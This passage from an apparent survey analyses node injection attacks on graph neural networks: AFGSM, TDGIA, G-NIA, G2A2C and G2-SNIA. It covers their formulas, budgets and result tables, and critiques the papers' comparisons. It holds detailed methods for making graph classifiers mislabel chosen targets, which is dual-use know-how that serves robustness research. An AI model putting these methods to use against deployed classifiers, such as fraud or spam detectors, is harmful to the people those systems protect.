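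For the target with two neighbours, the injected node counts for more than the target's own features. It also counts for about 1.6 times as much as each genuine neighbour, because it has fewer edges. *Structack* (2021) attributes this to the degree normalisation, which keeps hubs from dominating but makes a GNN more vulnerable to attackers with few edges. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports the same pattern among existing nodes, finding that the most damaging new neighbours usually had below-average degree and belonged to a different class from the target.

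A two-layer GCN mixes node features twice, which dilutes the injected features a little. If the neighbours' neighbours also have four edges, the injected features make up about 26% of the total weight at the target with two neighbours and 2% at the target with 48.

Experiments show the same dependence on degree. *Cluster Attack* (2021), which attaches fake nodes to its targets, succeeded less often against targets with more neighbours. When Ngo and colleagues re-ran attacks on targets chosen by degree, which included well-connected nodes, the attacks' measured strength was 9.8% lower on average than on targets chosen at random.

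The best edge is nearly always one directly to the target, because it gives the new node's features the most weight. At the target with two neighbours, that weight is 0.265. If the attacker connects the new node to one of those neighbours instead, its features reach the target only in the second round, with a weight of 0.068. In a two-layer GCN, the features of a node three steps away can't reach the target. The attack therefore depends mostly on which features the attacker gives the new node.

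### What the features can do once the edge is fixed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, worked out the best features for a simplified victim. Their attack, AFGSM (approximate fast gradient sign method), uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack, $\hat{A}^2XW$. In that model, an injected node with features $x$ and one edge to the target changes the gap between the correct class $c$ and a rival class $k$ by

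$$\alpha\,x\cdot(W_c-W_k),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(d+2)}}\left(\frac{1}{d+2}+\frac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $W_c$ and $W_k$ hold the weight of each word for the two classes. The factor $\alpha$ is 0.265 for $d=2$ and 0.052 for $d=48$. Since $\alpha$ is always positive, the attacker should include the words that count more for $k$ than for $c$ and leave out the rest.

The choice of words therefore depends only on the two classes. Cora has seven classes, so 42 word lists, one for each ordered pair of classes, would be enough to attack every paper. A policy gains little from looking at each target's neighbourhood in this linear model. It may gain more against an ordinary GCN, where the neighbourhood affects which values ReLU sets to zero.

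AFGSM draws as many words from the list as an average paper contains, and avoids any pair of words that never occurs together in a genuine paper. Drawing words from the list instead of taking those with the largest weights wastes part of the budget. Wang and colleagues also treat the target's degree as unchanged by the new edge. For a target with two neighbours, this overstates the injected node's weight (0.41 instead of 0.35), but it doesn't affect which words help.

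They also adapted older attacks to inject ten nodes with 20 edges in total, and compared starting with none, half or all of the new nodes connected to the target. Connecting all of them usually did the most damage, which is consistent with the weights above.

### TDGIA spreads scarce edges over many targets

*TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) started from the rules of KDD-CUP 2020, a competition in which attackers added nodes to a citation graph of 659,574 papers to make classifiers mislabel 50,000 of them. Attackers could add 500 nodes with up to 100 edges each, enough for one edge per target. They could not query the classifiers and had to use a surrogate model.

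TDGIA (topological defective graph injection attack) decides which targets get an edge with the score

$$\lambda_v=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,b}}+\frac{0.1}{\deg(v)},$$

where $b$ is the maximum number of edges per injected node. The two terms are the weights that a GCN and a network that averages its neighbours would give the new node. With $b=100$, a target with 2 neighbours scores about 7.5 times as high as one with 48. TDGIA also favours targets that the surrogate classifies correctly with high confidence, since the others may already be wrong.

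It then optimises the features by following the surrogate's gradients, within a fixed range so that simple filters don't remove the new nodes. The usual loss to minimise is $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient is $1/p$, so targets that the attack has already beaten would dominate the updates. Zou and colleagues instead minimise $\max(4+\ln p,\,0)^2$, whose gradient is zero once $p$ falls below $e^{-4}$, about 1.8%.

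TDGIA lowered the weighted average accuracy of the competition's twelve best defences from 68.57% to 60.49%, while the best submitted attack lowered it to 64.87%. Most of the top attacks lowered the accuracy of a plain, undefended GCN from 68.37% to below 35%.

With one target and one edge, TDGIA's score has no alternatives to rank, so only its feature optimiser is relevant to the comparisons below.

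Zou and colleagues also proved that node injection can change at least one prediction of any classifier whose predictions depend on the edges but not on how the nodes are numbered. Their proof merges two graphs with the same features but different edges, which roughly doubles the number of nodes, so it doesn't show whether injecting a single node is enough.

### G-NIA, a generator trained by gradients

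In practice, a single injected node is often enough to get a target misclassified. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues defined the problem as adding one node to the graph after training so that one or more chosen targets get the wrong label. To keep the node plausible, they required its continuous features to stay between the smallest and largest values in the data and limited how many of its binary features can be 1.

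The G-NIA paper first measures how much damage is possible. Its OPTI method optimizes the new node's features and edge by gradient descent through the classifier, separately for each target. Under this attack, with one node and one edge per target, a GCN misclassified 100% of nodes in a sample of Reddit posts, 98.60% in a sample of Amazon products (ogbn-products) and 94.98% in Citeseer. In the Citeseer test, the injected paper could have as many words as the longest genuine paper. Limiting it to the average number of words lowers the figure to 86.97%, so the larger feature budget adds eight points.

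OPTI takes 1.17 seconds per target and learns nothing that helps with the next one. Tao and colleagues therefore trained a generator, G-NIA (generalizable node injection attack), which produces the attack in a single pass. It works in two steps:

1. One network generates the features. Its inputs are the target's representation and the classifier's weights for the correct class and for the class the target is most likely to be mistaken for.
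2. Another network scores the target and its direct neighbours as places to attach the new node. Its inputs include the features generated in step 1, so the choice of edge can depend on them.

Choosing words or edges is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient. G-NIA therefore uses the Gumbel-Top-k technique, which adds random noise to the scores, turns them into near-discrete choices with a softmax, removes the top-scoring item and repeats until it has picked $k$ items. This makes the whole attack differentiable, and training reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Tao and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning partly because it has difficulty with so many discrete choices, and they suspect that this is why NIPA doesn't generate features.

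G-NIA made a GCN whose gradients it could use misclassify 99.90% of targets on Reddit and 98.76% on ogbn-products, all of them targets G-NIA hadn't trained on. It slightly exceeded OPTI on ogbn-products, so OPTI, which Tao and colleagues describe as exploring the upper bound, doesn't always find the best attack. On Citeseer, G-NIA and AFGSM both got about 85% of targets misclassified. G-NIA needs 2.5 milliseconds per target, and OPTI takes nearly 500 times as long.

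Realistic features alone weren't enough for a strong attack. One baseline gave the injected node the features of a random real node from the class the target was most likely to be mistaken for, and the misclassification rate never exceeded 34% across three victim models and three datasets.

Tao and colleagues then removed parts of G-NIA on Reddit. Replacing its features with those of a random node reduced performance the most, and replacing its edge with a random one cut performance by about half. When the edge network could no longer use the generated features, the rate fell from 99.9% to 62%. The random-edge result is weak evidence that choosing an edge is hard, because a random choice among a target and its four neighbours picks the target only one time in five. A fixed rule that always connects to the target would have been a better test.

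#### How far these results carry over

The Reddit graph in these experiments is much sparser than the original because sampling removed about 95% of each post's neighbours. Tao and colleagues sampled 12,000 of the 232,965 posts at random and kept the largest connected part, which has 10,004 posts and an average degree of 3.7. Zou and colleagues count 11.6 million edges in the full graph, which gives an average degree of about 100. If the original nodes all have the same degree, an injected node supplies about 24% of the sum in a target's first round of message passing when the target has 4 neighbours, and 7% when it has 100. A success rate near 100% on the sample is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work as well on the full graph.

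G-NIA transferred well to a different victim model when node features were continuous, but poorly when they were binary words. In one test, the attacker trained G-NIA on a surrogate GCN and then attacked a graph attention network (GAT). The misclassification rate was still 94.60% on Reddit and 95.00% on ogbn-products, which have continuous features. On Citeseer, which has binary features, it was only 36.49%, against 21.09% on the clean graph, and AFGSM did slightly better with 38.63%. Direct access to the victim's predictions could therefore help most when features are binary.

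### G2A2C replaces the surrogate with queries

In *Let Graph be the Go Board*, presented at AAAI 2023, Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022) proposed G2A2C, short for gradient-free graph advantage actor-critic. The attack learns from the victim model's outputs and needs no surrogate model. It is called gradient-free because it doesn't use the victim model's gradients, though the attacker trains its own networks by gradient descent.

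In each episode, the attacker targets one node $v$. It creates a new node with features, then adds up to $\beta_e$ edges one at a time, and can repeat this for up to $\beta_n$ nodes. The episode ends when the victim model's prediction for $v$ changes or the budget runs out. In the main experiments both budgets are 1, so each episode has two actions, creating the node and connecting it.

#### The node generator

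The generator is a two-layer GCN that runs on the part of the graph within two steps of the target. It joins a summary of this neighbourhood to the target's own representation and computes a number $z_i$ for each possible feature $i$. For binary features, it then sets

$$x_i=\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\log z_i+g_i)/\tau}}\right),$$

where $g_i$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 1. The result is 1 exactly when $g_i>-\log z_i$, which happens with probability $1-e^{-z_i}$. A word with $z_i=0.01$ appears in about 1% of attempts, and one with $z_i=3$ in about 95%. This randomness lets the attacker try different combinations of words.

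Rounding has no useful gradient, so G2A2C uses a straight-through estimator. G2A2C builds the node with the rounded value but computes gradients as if it had used the unrounded one. The temperature therefore affects learning but not how often a word appears. For continuous features, the generator outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each feature and draws the value from the normal distribution they define.

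Ju and colleagues chose actor-critic over Q-learning mainly because their attack generates all the features at once. In the preprint *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks*, where they first described the attack under the name GA2C, they note that there are more than $10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 words out of 1,000. A Q-learner that treats each combination as one action would have to compare the values of all of them, while an actor only has to sample one.

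An additional loss keeps the features realistic. For binary features it is $(\lVert x\rVert/\lVert X\rVert-\beta_f)^2$, and the main experiments set $\beta_f=0$. Read literally, this pushes the injected node towards having no words. The preprint's version makes more sense, because it penalises the squared difference between the number of words and a budget set to the average in the data. In both versions the generator can deviate from the budget if that makes the attack stronger, whereas G-NIA picks a fixed number of words.

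#### The edge sampler and the critic

The edge sampler is another two-layer GCN. It joins the new node's features to the representation of every candidate node, scores each candidate, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax and samples one candidate. Before the softmax, it adds 1 to the scores of the target's existing neighbours, which multiplies their odds by about 2.7. The preprint reports that the attack works equally well without this bonus but takes noticeably longer to train.

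A third network, the critic, estimates the loss the attack will eventually reach. Its inputs are the target's representation in the current graph and the victim's output for the target.

#### The reward needs scores

Let $p_0$ be the probability that the victim gives its original prediction for $v$ before an edge is added, and $p_1$ the probability it gives that class afterwards. Each new edge earns the change in the victim's loss,

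$$r=(-\ln p_1)-(-\ln p_0)=\ln\frac{p_0}{p_1},$$

with a bonus if the prediction changes by the end of the episode. Creating a node earns nothing, because a node without edges can't affect the target. The loss refers to the victim's original prediction, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true label.

Suppose the victim gives the original class a probability of 0.80. If one set of features lowers this to 0.45 and the next most likely class reaches 0.40, the prediction stays the same but the attacker still gets a reward of $\ln(0.80/0.45)=0.58$. If another set lowers it to 0.35 and the other class reaches 0.50, the prediction changes and the attacker gets 0.83 plus the bonus. An attacker who could see only labels would get no reward for the first set, even though it came close to changing the prediction.

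This reward requires score access, and so does the critic, which takes the victim's probabilities as input. Ju and colleagues call the setting black-box, as Dai and colleagues did for RL-S2V's label-only attack, but G2A2C gets much more information from each query.

One experiment in the preprint gives a rough idea of how much the attack gains from the scores. It used the change in accuracy as the reward, which depends only on whether predictions are right. With three injected nodes per target, the GCN's accuracy after the attack was then 71.3% instead of 57.1% on Cora, 56.4% instead of 51.8% on Citeseer, and 59.8% instead of 52.8% on Pubmed. Clean accuracy on Cora was 81.5%, so the attack lost more than half its effect there.

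#### Training, and what one edge leaves to learn

For each edge action $a$, the policy loss is $-\ln p(a)\,(R-V)$, where $R$ is the discounted sum of rewards from that point on and $V$ is the critic's estimate of it. Training makes an edge more likely to be chosen when $R$ exceeds $V$. G2A2C stores experience in a memory buffer, but in the preprint's algorithm the buffer starts empty on each pass, so the networks learn from fresh episodes, as actor-critic methods require.

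With one node and one edge, there is only one reward, so $R$ equals it. The discount factor has no effect and there is nothing to plan. The critic learns how vulnerable each target is, so that the attacker doesn't credit its choice of features for a success that came from an easy target.

The preprint's algorithm also stores only the edge actions, so the policy loss reaches the node generator indirectly, through the features that the edge sampler takes as input. G2A2C therefore needs the straight-through trick, whereas an ordinary policy gradient could train the generator directly from the probability of the features it sampled.

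Ju and colleagues don't report how many queries the training takes. Each one-edge episode needs at least one query after the edge is added, and each target also needs one query on the clean graph. On the three standard citation graphs, a pass over the 1,000 test nodes would take at least 1,000 queries, and training repeats such passes. According to the preprint, they stopped training when the test accuracy stopped improving and kept the best model, which suggests that they tuned the attacker on the same nodes they tested it on. So unlike RL-S2V's results on its second test set, their results don't show whether the policy works on targets it has never queried.

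### Results on eight datasets

The table gives the misclassification rate, in percent, of a two-layer GCN after an attack that injects one node with one edge. The first four datasets have binary features and the last four have continuous ones. Computers and Photo are Amazon product graphs, and Wiki.CS is a graph of Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | Clean | NIPA | NIPA with G2A2C's features | AFGSM | TDGIA | G-NIA | G2A2C |
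|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.4 | 18.6 | 25.3 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 36.3 |
| Citeseer | 21.1 | 21.1 | 33.5 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 36.5 | 49.4 |
| Computers | 24.4 | 25.0 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Photo | 17.8 | 17.8 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 25.2 | 33.6 |
| OGB-Products | 24.3 | 25.9 | 65.3 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 97.4 |
| Reddit | 8.5 | 12.5 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 91.8 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
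| Pubmed | 21.9 | 21.9 | 45.0 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| Wiki.CS | 21.3 | 25.2 | 56.0 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 86.6 |

G2A2C was the most effective attack on every dataset. Its lead over the next-best attack ranged from 1.1 points on Photo to 6.8 on Cora, and Ju and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant.

These rates include targets that the GCN got wrong before any attack. Assuming those stay wrong, G2A2C caused errors on about 22% of the nodes the GCN had classified correctly in Cora, 36% in Citeseer and 99% in Reddit. So even the best attack in the table failed on most of the correctly classified Cora papers.

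#### Some baselines come from a different victim

The comparison has a problem on Citeseer, OGB-Products and Reddit. Its twelve figures for the clean graph, NIPA, AFGSM and G-NIA match, to rounding, those that Tao and colleagues had published for attacks on a GAT through a surrogate GCN, but Ju and colleagues describe the victim as a GCN. The misclassification rate on the clean Citeseer graph is also odd, because it is 21.1% here but the preprint's GCN misclassified 29.7% of the test papers.

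The most likely explanation is that Ju and colleagues took these baselines from the GAT results. If so, the table compares G2A2C's attack on one model with the baselines' attacks on another. When G-NIA could use the GCN's gradients, it reached 99.90% on Reddit and 98.76% on ogbn-products, more than G2A2C. G-NIA had a different level of access in that test, but the result means G2A2C's lead on these datasets isn't reliable. G2A2C also leads on the other five datasets, which don't have this problem.

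#### Why NIPA barely registers

NIPA raised Cora's misclassification rate only from 18.4% to 18.6% and had no measurable effect on Citeseer, Photo or Pubmed. These results are weak evidence about NIPA as Sun and colleagues designed it. Their attack relies partly on false training labels, which have no effect on a victim that has already finished training. With one edge, NIPA chooses only one node to connect to, and it is trained to lower accuracy across the whole graph, not to change one particular prediction. It also doesn't learn features, which account for most of an attack's effect at this budget. Ju and colleagues may also have run DeepRobust's unfinished version of NIPA, since they took some of their baselines from that library.

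In a better test from the table, NIPA used the features that G2A2C had generated. Its misclassification rate rose from 18.6% to 25.3% on Cora, from 12.5% to 44.2% on Reddit and from 25.9% to 65.3% on OGB-Products.

Tao and colleagues found a related problem when they adapted NIPA for evasion. They took the average features of the class that NIPA had assigned to the fake node, added noise and converted the result to the form of genuine features. On Citeseer this did about as well as a random node. The average of 0-or-1 word indicators is usually close to zero, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 largely decides which words the node gets. When Tao and colleagues left the features continuous and ran the original poisoning attack, they reproduced the published results. They conclude that NIPA succeeded because it gave fake papers continuous features that no genuine paper has.

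#### Why continuous features make the attack easier

On the four datasets with binary features, G2A2C made the GCN misclassify 19% to 36% of the targets it had classified correctly before the attack. On the four with continuous features, the range was 67% to 99%.

The linear model explains much of this gap. An injected paper can contain only a limited number of words, and each word either contributes its weight or doesn't. With continuous features, the attacker can shift every feature a little in the most harmful direction, and the effects add up over all 602 features in Reddit or 500 in Pubmed. Tao and colleagues limit the range of each feature, but an injected node can still take an extreme value within that range in every feature at once. Ju and colleagues add that changes to binary features give less smooth feedback, which makes learning harder.

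Degree and the number of classes also matter, but they can't explain the whole gap. Reddit's 41 classes give the attacker many ways to cause a mistake, but the attack also worked on two thirds of the correctly classified papers in Pubmed, which has only three classes. Wiki.CS has about 37 edges per node, slightly more than Amazon Photo (31) and Amazon Computers (36), yet G2A2C succeeded on 83% of its correctly classified targets, compared with 19% on Photo and 24% on Computers.

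#### Features and edges work together

Ju and colleagues gave G2A2C's features to Nettack and let Nettack choose the edge. This combination reached 27.4% on Cora, compared with 24.3% for Nettack with random features and 36.3% for G2A2C. They attribute the remaining gap between Nettack and G2A2C to G2A2C's edge sampler.

The preprint also tests the features and edges separately by randomizing one or both. With one injected node and an average number of edges, a fully random attack left the GCN with 81.1% accuracy on Cora. Accuracy fell to 78.2% with learned features and random edges, and to 78.8% with learned edges and random features. Learning both lowered it to 70.8%, a drop of 10.3 points, which is about twice the sum of the separate drops. Tao and colleagues saw the same dependence between features and edges when they hid the features from G-NIA's edge network.

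Neither group tested the obvious rule of keeping the learned features and always connecting the injected node to the target. Given the weights above, that rule should be hard to beat in a one-edge attack on a GCN.

### Other victim models

An attack that relies on a surrogate should work less well when the victim has a different architecture, while one that queries the victim directly should not have this problem. Ju and colleagues tested this on three citation graphs with four victims: GCN, GAT, SGC (a GCN without the ReLU) and APPNP (which spreads information over many more steps). G-NIA and TDGIA used a GCN surrogate throughout. Each cell gives the misclassification rate for TDGIA, then for G2A2C.

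| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 29.5 / 36.3 | 44.2 / 49.4 | 67.2 / 74.1 |
| SGC | 35.2 / 41.6 | 51.2 / 53.8 | 74.4 / 76.3 |
| GAT | 28.3 / 33.4 | 52.1 / 55.6 | 81.2 / 85.0 |
| APPNP | 29.1 / 36.4 | 43.8 / 48.0 | 69.6 / 82.9 |

G2A2C beat TDGIA and G-NIA in all twelve combinations. Ju and colleagues conclude that its gradient-free design protects it from wrong assumptions about the victim.

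The results support this conclusion only weakly. When TDGIA's surrogate had the wrong architecture, its misclassification rate fell by at most 1.2 points and rose by as much as 14. G2A2C's average lead over TDGIA was 6.3 points when the surrogate had the right architecture and 5.3 points when it didn't. If querying the victim protected the attacker against a bad surrogate, the lead should have grown. The table also omits the misclassification rates of SGC, GAT and APPNP before the attack, so part of the variation between victims may have nothing to do with the attacks.

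### Which budget matters most

Ju and colleagues varied the number of injected nodes per target, the number of edges per node and the allowed shift in features. Adding nodes strengthened the attack most, and three per target brought the GCN's accuracy down to around 10% on all datasets. Allowing a larger feature shift had the second-largest effect, lowering accuracy to below 10% at a shift of 0.5, after which the effect levelled off. Adding edges per node had the smallest effect.

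Under GCN's weights, adding nodes helps the attacker more than adding edges. If a target has two neighbours of degree four, one injected node supplies 34% of the weight in the target's first-round sum, and three supply 62%. If the attacker instead connects a single injected node to one of the target's neighbours as well, the node's features reach the target by two routes, but each of its edges gets a smaller weight. In the linear model, the total weight of its features falls from 0.265 to 0.217. Extra edges still helped slightly in the experiments, perhaps because G2A2C adds another edge only after the earlier ones have failed.

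The preprint ranks the budgets differently, with nodes first, then edges, then features. Different definitions explain part of the disagreement, since the preprint counts the words in a node and starts from an average number of edges per node instead of one. The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile. The two papers describe nearly the same attack, but three injected nodes left the GCN with 57.1% accuracy on Cora in the preprint and around 10% in the published paper. Both rank the number of injected nodes first, but neither gives a dependable estimate of how much damage each extra node does.

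## Choosing an injected node's features one at a time, in G2-SNIA and TEANI (2023 to 2025)

G2A2C samples all the words of its new node in one action, so the choice of one word can't depend on the others. G2-SNIA (2023) and TEANI (2025) start with an empty node, always connect it to the target, and add one word per action. Neither method therefore has to learn where to connect the node. On Citeseer, G2-SNIA gives the injected node 54 words, so one episode lasts 54 actions, although the attacker adds only one node and one edge.

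Choosing features one at a time keeps each choice small, since on Cora the policy picks one of at most 1,433 words. The order of the words doesn't affect the finished node, so the sequence is only a way of searching for a good set. A greedy attacker can build a node the same way, by adding the word that helps most at each step. To be useful, reinforcement learning has to find better sets than the greedy attacker does, or equally good ones with less access to the victim model.

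### G2-SNIA forces a chosen label

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, set themselves a harder goal than misclassification. The attacker names a label $y$ in advance, and the attack succeeds only if the victim assigns that label to the target $v$. It is an evasion attack with score access, and the attacker also knows the graph and all node features. The attacker looks for the features $x$ of the injected node that solve

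$$\min_{x}\; -\ln p_y(v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x\rVert_0\le\Delta_f,$$

where $p_y(v)$ is the victim's probability for label $y$ after the injection and $\lVert x\rVert_0$ counts the words. The budget $\Delta_f$ is the number of words in the longest genuine paper. Wang and colleagues had allowed AFGSM only the average number.

The state consists of the target node, the chosen label $y$, and the graph with the partly built injected node. G2-SNIA represents the target as a vector, computed by one round of GCN aggregation without learned weights, with the injected node among the neighbours. It represents the label as the average of the same kind of vector over all nodes that the victim model assigns to $y$ on the clean graph. The two vectors together have 2,866 entries on Cora.

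Each action adds one word to the injected node. A mask sets the probability of words already on the node to zero, so the policy can't waste an action by choosing one again.

**Reward.** Each word earns the change in the log-probability of the chosen label,

$$r_t=\ln p_y(v)_{t+1}-\ln p_y(v)_t.$$

If a word raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.20, the reward is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Without discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to $\ln(p_{\text{end}}/p_{\text{start}})$, so they depend only on the finished node. NIPA's ±1 rewards lack this property. Chen and colleagues discount by 0.99 per step, which multiplies the last of 54 rewards by 0.59, so the agent slightly prefers to add strong words early.

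PPO trains a six-layer policy network and a four-layer critic, both with 512 units per layer. In each round, the current policy builds nodes for randomly drawn pairs of target and label, and PPO updates both networks on these episodes and then discards them. The clipping range is 0.1, half the typical value, and a small entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable choices, keeps the policy from settling too soon. The policy samples words from its probabilities during training and always takes the most probable word during the final attack.

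Chen and colleagues call the method generalizable because one policy serves all targets and labels for a given victim model. However, they train the policy on targets from the same set of 1,000 nodes on which they measure success, so the results don't show how well it attacks nodes it has never queried.

### A budget of three words

A small example shows when a learned sequence can beat a greedy one. The attacker can put three words on the injected node, chosen from six, A to F. The victim model chooses between two labels. Let $g$ be the score of the attacker's target label minus the score of the other label. It starts at $-3$, and the attack succeeds if it rises above zero. The probability of the target label is $1/(1+e^{-g})$.

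Words A, B and C raise the gap by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Words D, E and F all feed one hidden unit of the victim, whose ReLU outputs zero unless at least two are present. Together they add $2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(n-1)$ to the gap, where $n$ is how many of the three the node has.

| | First word | Second word | Third word | Total reward | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | A: gap −2.1, reward 0.83 | B: gap −1.3, reward 0.67 | C: gap −0.6, reward 0.50 | 2.01 | 0.35 |
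| Learned | D: gap −3.0, reward 0 | E: gap −1.0, reward 1.74 | F: gap +1.0, reward 1.00 | 2.74 | 0.73 |

The greedy attacker never picks D, because D has no effect on its own. The set D, E, F is the only one of the 20 possible sets that succeeds.

Actor-critic learning can find it, because the critic estimates the reward that follows a word as well as the word's immediate reward. An untrained policy that picks words at random gets an average reward of 1.89 per episode. Episodes that start with D average 2.05, and those that start with A average 1.77. The advantage of D is therefore +0.16 and that of A is −0.12, although A gives an immediate reward of 0.83 and D gives none. Training raises the probability of D, so E and F follow it more often, which raises the value of D further.

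If the hidden unit had no ReLU, every word would add a fixed amount and the greedy choice would be best. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a GCN without ReLUs when the goal is to raise the chosen label's score against all the others combined.

A linear surrogate with the victim's weights would give D, E and F 2 points each and find the right answer in this example, but only by luck. If the hidden unit stayed inactive until the node had four of its words, the surrogate would still select D, E and F, and the attack would gain nothing. An attacker who queries the victim would notice that these words had no effect.

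### Against attacks that use a surrogate

Chen and colleagues compared G2-SNIA with AFGSM and GB-FGSM. GB-FGSM comes from the backdoor attack by Chen, Peng and colleagues, which uses a single trigger node meant to make the model assign a chosen label to any node it is attached to. Like G2-SNIA, GB-FGSM starts with an empty node and adds one word at a time, but without any learning. It picks the most promising word by gradient and recomputes the gradients after each addition. AFGSM computes the gradients once and takes all its words from that ranking.

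Both attacks computed their gradients on Nettack's linear surrogate, which Chen and colleagues trained on the same labelled nodes as the victims. Chen and colleagues also strengthened Wang and colleagues' AFGSM by dropping its ban on unusual word pairs and taking the words with the largest gradients. Two further baselines use no gradients. "Random" copies the words of a random node that the victim assigns to the chosen label, and "MostAttr" takes the most common words among all the nodes with that predicted label.

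The tests used the largest connected parts of Cora, Citeseer and the citation graph DBLP, which has 16,191 nodes and four classes. The victims were GCN, SGC, TAGCN and GCNII. TAGCN mixes information from several distances within one layer, and GCNII is a deep GCN that feeds each node's initial representation back in at every layer. The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 targets that had the chosen label after the attack, for six of the 68 combinations of dataset, victim and label.

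| Dataset, victim, label | Clean | Random | MostAttr | AFGSM | GB-FGSM | G2-SNIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN, 0 | 9.3 | 13.6 | 37.5 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 70.4 |
| Citeseer, GCNII, 0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 33.6 |
| DBLP, TAGCN, 3 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 32.5 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| DBLP, GCN, 0 | 49.0 | 61.6 | 92.6 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| DBLP, GCN, 1 | 29.5 | 38.8 | 51.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
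| DBLP, GCN, 2 | 11.0 | 15.8 | 54.4 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 |

These rates include targets that already had the chosen label. On DBLP, almost half of the targets had label 0 before the attack, and simply copying the most common words of that class raised the share to 92.6%.

Against a GCN, reinforcement learning brought almost no improvement on Cora and DBLP, and for label 2 on DBLP, G2-SNIA did slightly worse than both surrogate attacks. Its large gains were against GCNII and TAGCN. Against GCNII on Citeseer's label 0, it succeeded nearly three times as often as AFGSM but still failed on two thirds of the targets.

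The surrogate explains most of this pattern. It has the same two rounds of mixing as a GCN, so a word that helps against one usually helps against the other. GCNII is much deeper and repeatedly reuses a node's own features, so the surrogate's ranking of words is less reliable against it. The averages over all labels show the same pattern. The last column gives GB-FGSM's result when it can use the victim's own gradients.

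| Dataset | Victim | AFGSM, surrogate | GB-FGSM, surrogate | G2-SNIA | GB-FGSM, victim's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 75.36 | 75.20 | 75.99 | 76.41 |
| Cora | SGC | 81.56 | 81.73 | 85.21 | 85.36 |
| Cora | TAGCN | 67.94 | 67.90 | 73.31 | 73.69 |
| Cora | GCNII | 47.31 | 47.31 | 54.77 | 54.76 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 78.15 | 78.30 | 81.45 | 81.67 |
| Citeseer | SGC | 83.08 | 83.13 | 87.65 | 87.67 |
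| Citeseer | TAGCN | 74.77 | 75.07 | 83.38 | 83.63 |
| Citeseer | GCNII | 47.13 | 47.00 | 62.13 | 62.43 |
| DBLP | GCN | 75.82 | 75.72 | 76.12 | 76.38 |
| DBLP | SGC | 84.38 | 84.30 | 85.93 | 85.98 |
| DBLP | TAGCN | 61.17 | 61.23 | 69.95 | 68.10 |
| DBLP | GCNII | 68.92 | 68.82 | 72.97 | 72.18 |

Averaged over the three datasets, G2-SNIA's lead over the better surrogate attack is 1.4 points on GCN, 3.2 on SGC, 7.5 on TAGCN and 8.8 on GCNII. SGC doesn't quite fit the explanation, because it is linear like the surrogate and should be the easiest victim model to imitate. Two models with similar formulas can learn different word weights if their training differs, and Chen and colleagues don't say how it differed here.

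An attacker couldn't have spotted the bad matches by comparing clean accuracy, because the surrogate's was within two points of each victim's, including GCNII's, on every dataset.

### What learning adds when the greedy attack has the same information

The table's last column is the paper's most useful test of reinforcement learning. On Cora and Citeseer, GB-FGSM with the victim's gradients and G2-SNIA are always within half a point of each other. Since GB-FGSM doesn't plan ahead, most of G2-SNIA's lead over the surrogate attacks must come from information about the victim. On Citeseer with GCNII, GB-FGSM gained 15.4 points when it used the victim's gradients instead of the surrogate's, and G2-SNIA led the surrogate attacks by 15.0.

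So traps like the one in the six-word example seem to be rare in these classifiers, or G2-SNIA misses them too. The best evidence that planning helps comes from DBLP, where G2-SNIA beat the greedy attack with full access by 1.9 points on TAGCN and 0.8 on GCNII.

Recomputing the gradients after every word matters more. With the victim's gradients, AFGSM, which ranks the words once, did about as well as GB-FGSM on SGC (85.26% against 85.36% on Cora). On DBLP with TAGCN, it reached only 53.45%, almost 15 points below GB-FGSM. Chen, Peng and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the words have to depend on the target. Their trigger node for Cora had one fixed list of 50 words per label, chosen with full access to a GCN. The node moved between 68% and 97% of the test papers to the chosen label.

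G2-SNIA still did something that GB-FGSM couldn't, since it came within half a point of the white-box result without any gradients from the victim.

The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of label. On Cora with GCNII, G2-SNIA succeeded on 83.5% of targets for label 2, the largest class (726 papers), and on 16.8% for label 5, the smallest (131 papers). Chen and colleagues suspect that the distribution of labels in the training set and the victim model's architecture cause these differences.

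### Other word budgets without retraining

Chen and colleagues trained each policy with one word budget, then tested it with smaller and larger ones. The average probability of the chosen label rose almost continuously as the policy added words, even past the training budget, but each word helped less than the one before. They conclude that the policy picks the most influential words first.

This is convenient for an attacker, who can train once and decide later how many words look safe. But it suggests that the policy plans little for its budget. Neither network receives the number of words remaining, so the policy can't choose differently when it has three words left than when it has thirty. In the six-word example, an attacker with one word should pick A and an attacker with three should pick D. The plots don't show whether a policy trained for 20 words would beat the first 20 words chosen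 by a policy trained for 54.

### TEANI stops when the label changes

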